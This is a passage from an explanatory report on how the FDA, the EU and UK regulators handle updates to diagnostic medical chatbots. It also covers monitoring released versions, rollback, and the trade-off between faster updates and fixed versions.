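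The FDA expects developers to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one, using pass marks set in advance. The test data should represent the patients who will use the device and generally come from different sites than the training data. New cases from the generator used in training would not meet this standard. If a version fails because of the planned change, the developer should record the failure and not release that version.

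Some changes fall outside any plan of this kind. In one example, a manufacturer has an authorised plan for software that helps primary care clinicians assess skin lesions, but wants to release a version that advises patients directly. That version needs a new submission because the new users bring risks that the plan did not address. Adding a new diagnostic function or a new group of patients would also normally require a new submission.

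Even a planned change needs a new submission if the developer departs from the agreed method. In one example, a manufacturer retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard to decide which answers are correct. A chatbot developer who replaced the judge model or clinician panel named in its plan might also need a new submission.

Of the three changes in the table, a specific change to the case mix would probably be the easiest to plan. New wording may not need a submission if it can't significantly affect safety. A new reward is harder to plan. The FDA's examples of what developers may change include the loss function (the formula that training minimises), and a reward has a similar role. A developer could therefore plan one particular change to the reward, but "adjusting the reward as needed" would probably be too vague.

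The guidance is not binding, but once the FDA has authorised a plan, developers must follow it. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell. A plan may also cover updates that software makes automatically. However, an FDA official said in late 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive.

### Chatbots that advise patients directly

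The FDA has not yet issued guidance specific to medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not change its policy. Formal guidance could be months or years away, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington. The FDA published its earlier discussion paper on AI devices that change in 2019 and its final guidance on change control plans in 2024.

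The FDA's discussion paper assesses risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, describes some of the FDA's examples. Software that advises someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks as high risk, even though it only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive.

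The FDA is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk because patients are less able to judge its output, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper treats both too little and too much urgency as possible safety problems, so a chatbot that sent every patient to hospital could still be judged unsafe.

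The proposed tests cover several failures that training in simulation can cause, including premature closure and false reassurance. Graders would have to be independent of both the device's developer and the company behind the underlying model, and Innolitics notes that this would apply to AI judges too. Google relied on Gemini to grade a Gemini-based chatbot in most of ResidencyRL's tests, but it could not do so for approval if the FDA adopted this rule.

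The discussion paper does not settle which health chatbots count as medical devices. US law excludes some software that supports health professionals, provided they can check the basis for its recommendations. A chatbot that diagnoses patients directly would be hard to fit under this exclusion, because no professional is there to check that basis.

The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of which don't use generative AI, MedTech Dive reports. The closest to a diagnostic chatbot seems to be a product that the FDA cleared in December 2025 and UpDoc (2026) announced the following June. Innolitics describes it as a narrow system, supervised by clinicians, in which a language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol governs the care. The FDA does not appear to have authorised any chatbot that, like AMIE and ResidencyRL, interviews patients about new symptoms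 and works out a diagnosis.

Authorisation would not show that a diagnostic chatbot benefits patients. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices had links to registered prospective trials. Only three had evaluations based on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

### European and British rules

In the EU, a diagnostic chatbot comes under both the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 and the AI Act of 2024. The device regulation has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It belongs in class III if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, which seems to cover a chatbot that gives advice about chest pain.

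An independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer of a device in class IIa or above before the device goes on sale. For class III devices, the notified body must also approve later changes that could affect safety or performance.

The AI Act classes AI devices that need this kind of assessment as high-risk, and Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The Act's general definition also excludes changes planned in the initial assessment, so developers who train in simulation and release frozen versions should be able to avoid a new assessment under the Act by planning their updates in advance. They would still need any approval that the device regulation requires.

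Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Suppose a chatbot mistakes angina for reflux, a busy doctor accepts the suggestion, and the diagnosis goes into the patient's record. If the developer later trains the chatbot on that record, the training will treat reflux as the correct diagnosis.

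The device regulation already applies. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules were to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028, and in December 2025 it proposed removing medical devices from the direct scope of most of these rules. Developers should check the consolidated text of the Act before planning around these dates.

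The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published principles for change control plans with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023. It also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators work out how to test new kinds of AI device. The first group of products included a service for monitoring AI tools in hospitals and a language model that answers clinicians' questions from official guidelines. None was a chatbot trained to diagnose patients by practising on simulated ones, so the programme's first findings provide little evidence about self-play.

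### Monitoring a released version

Developers should freeze the version that patients use and train its successor separately. They should also store the version number with every conversation. If they later discover that one version gave dangerous advice about a drug, they will know which patients to contact.

A frozen version can still become less safe, because patients, diseases and treatment guidelines change. The company that supplies the underlying model may also update it. Developers should have a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of any change. Innolitics suggests rerunning a performance test every night to detect unannounced changes.

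Before each update, developers should test the new version on a fixed set of real cases whose diagnoses have been confirmed by tests or later events. These cases should date from before the chatbot came into use, so that its advice can't have influenced the diagnoses. Developers should also test the new version on a separate, new batch of recent cases. If scores rise on the old cases and fall on the recent ones, the model may have overfitted to the old set or fallen behind current practice.

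Clinicians should also read a random sample of real conversations, because it can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. Even a large random sample can miss rare errors, so they should add conversations about high-risk complaints and any in which the patient argued with the advice.

The conversations alone will not reveal most missed emergencies. A man who has a heart attack after being told to take an antacid is unlikely to return to the chat to report it. To find such cases, the health service has to check which users needed emergency care within, say, a week of being told they could wait. Clinicians can then read those users' conversations and decide whether the chatbot should have recognised the danger.

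Developers and hospitals need a data-sharing agreement before release, because developers hold the conversations and hospitals hold the patient outcomes. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Developers may be best equipped to evaluate the model, but they can't count missed emergencies without the hospitals' help.

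Developers should keep the chatbot's own conversations out of later training unless the diagnosis has been independently confirmed and a clinician has judged the questions and advice sound. Training on model-made text can cause a loss of variety, and the chatbot may have falsely reassured a patient who was grateful at the end of the conversation.

Even this check can skew the data. Patients whom the chatbot sends to hospital usually have tests, while those it sends home often don't. If developers kept only conversations with confirmed diagnoses, they would have too few patients who were sent home. They can reduce this by following up a random sample of those patients.

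Developers should also be able to roll back an update, or return to the previous version. They need to keep that version complete, with its prompts, tools and stored experience, and practise the switch beforehand. They should decide in advance which results would trigger a rollback, such as a set number of missed emergencies. Rollback may be impossible if the previous version depends on a supplier's model that is no longer available.

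### Faster updates or fixed versions

Patients can be harmed while a correction is being tested and approved. Suppose a released chatbot fails to recognise heart attacks without chest pain, and this seriously harms four patients a month. If testing the correction takes three months, 12 more patients will be harmed.

But a hasty update could introduce a new error. Suppose the update has a one in ten chance of causing an error that harms 20 patients a month and takes three months to discover. The expected harm is 0.1 × 20 × 3 = 6 patients, so releasing the update immediately would be safer than waiting. If the chance were one in four, the expected harm would be 15 patients, and waiting would be safer, assuming that testing would catch the error. Developers rarely know this chance, and it is especially hard to estimate after a change of reward.

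The FDA has asked in a discussion paper whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for better monitoring afterwards. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, supports the exchange. It argues that monitoring finds failures that earlier studies can't predict, and that the cost of those studies can bankrupt a company. Innolitics would benefit from having more devices to work on, but its first point is sound. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that rules either too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools.

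Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will go far in this direction, because it has been reluctant to make similar exchanges for other devices. Caution is reasonable for diagnostic chatbots, because an increase in rare errors can take many conversations to detect. Suppose the old version misses an emergency in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and the new version in 2. By the formula used for release tests, developers would need about 23,500 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Over those conversations, the new version would miss about 47 emergencies.

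A large service could have that many conversations in a few days, but the hospital records would take longer to arrive. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for release tests that can find the same error in simulation, where it harms nobody. Monitoring is most useful for errors that simulation can't reveal.

Developers can often act on a known danger without waiting for a retrained model. Within hours, they could stop the chatbot from handling the affected complaint and send those patients to a nurse. They could also add a fixed rule outside the model, such as advising anyone over 50 who reports sudden breathlessness to seek urgent care. Such a rule would send some people to hospital needlessly, but clinicians can read and test it much faster than they can test new weights. Meanwhile, the retrained version can go through the full release test. If it passes, developers should give it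 to a small share of patients and wait for their outcomes before replacing the old version.
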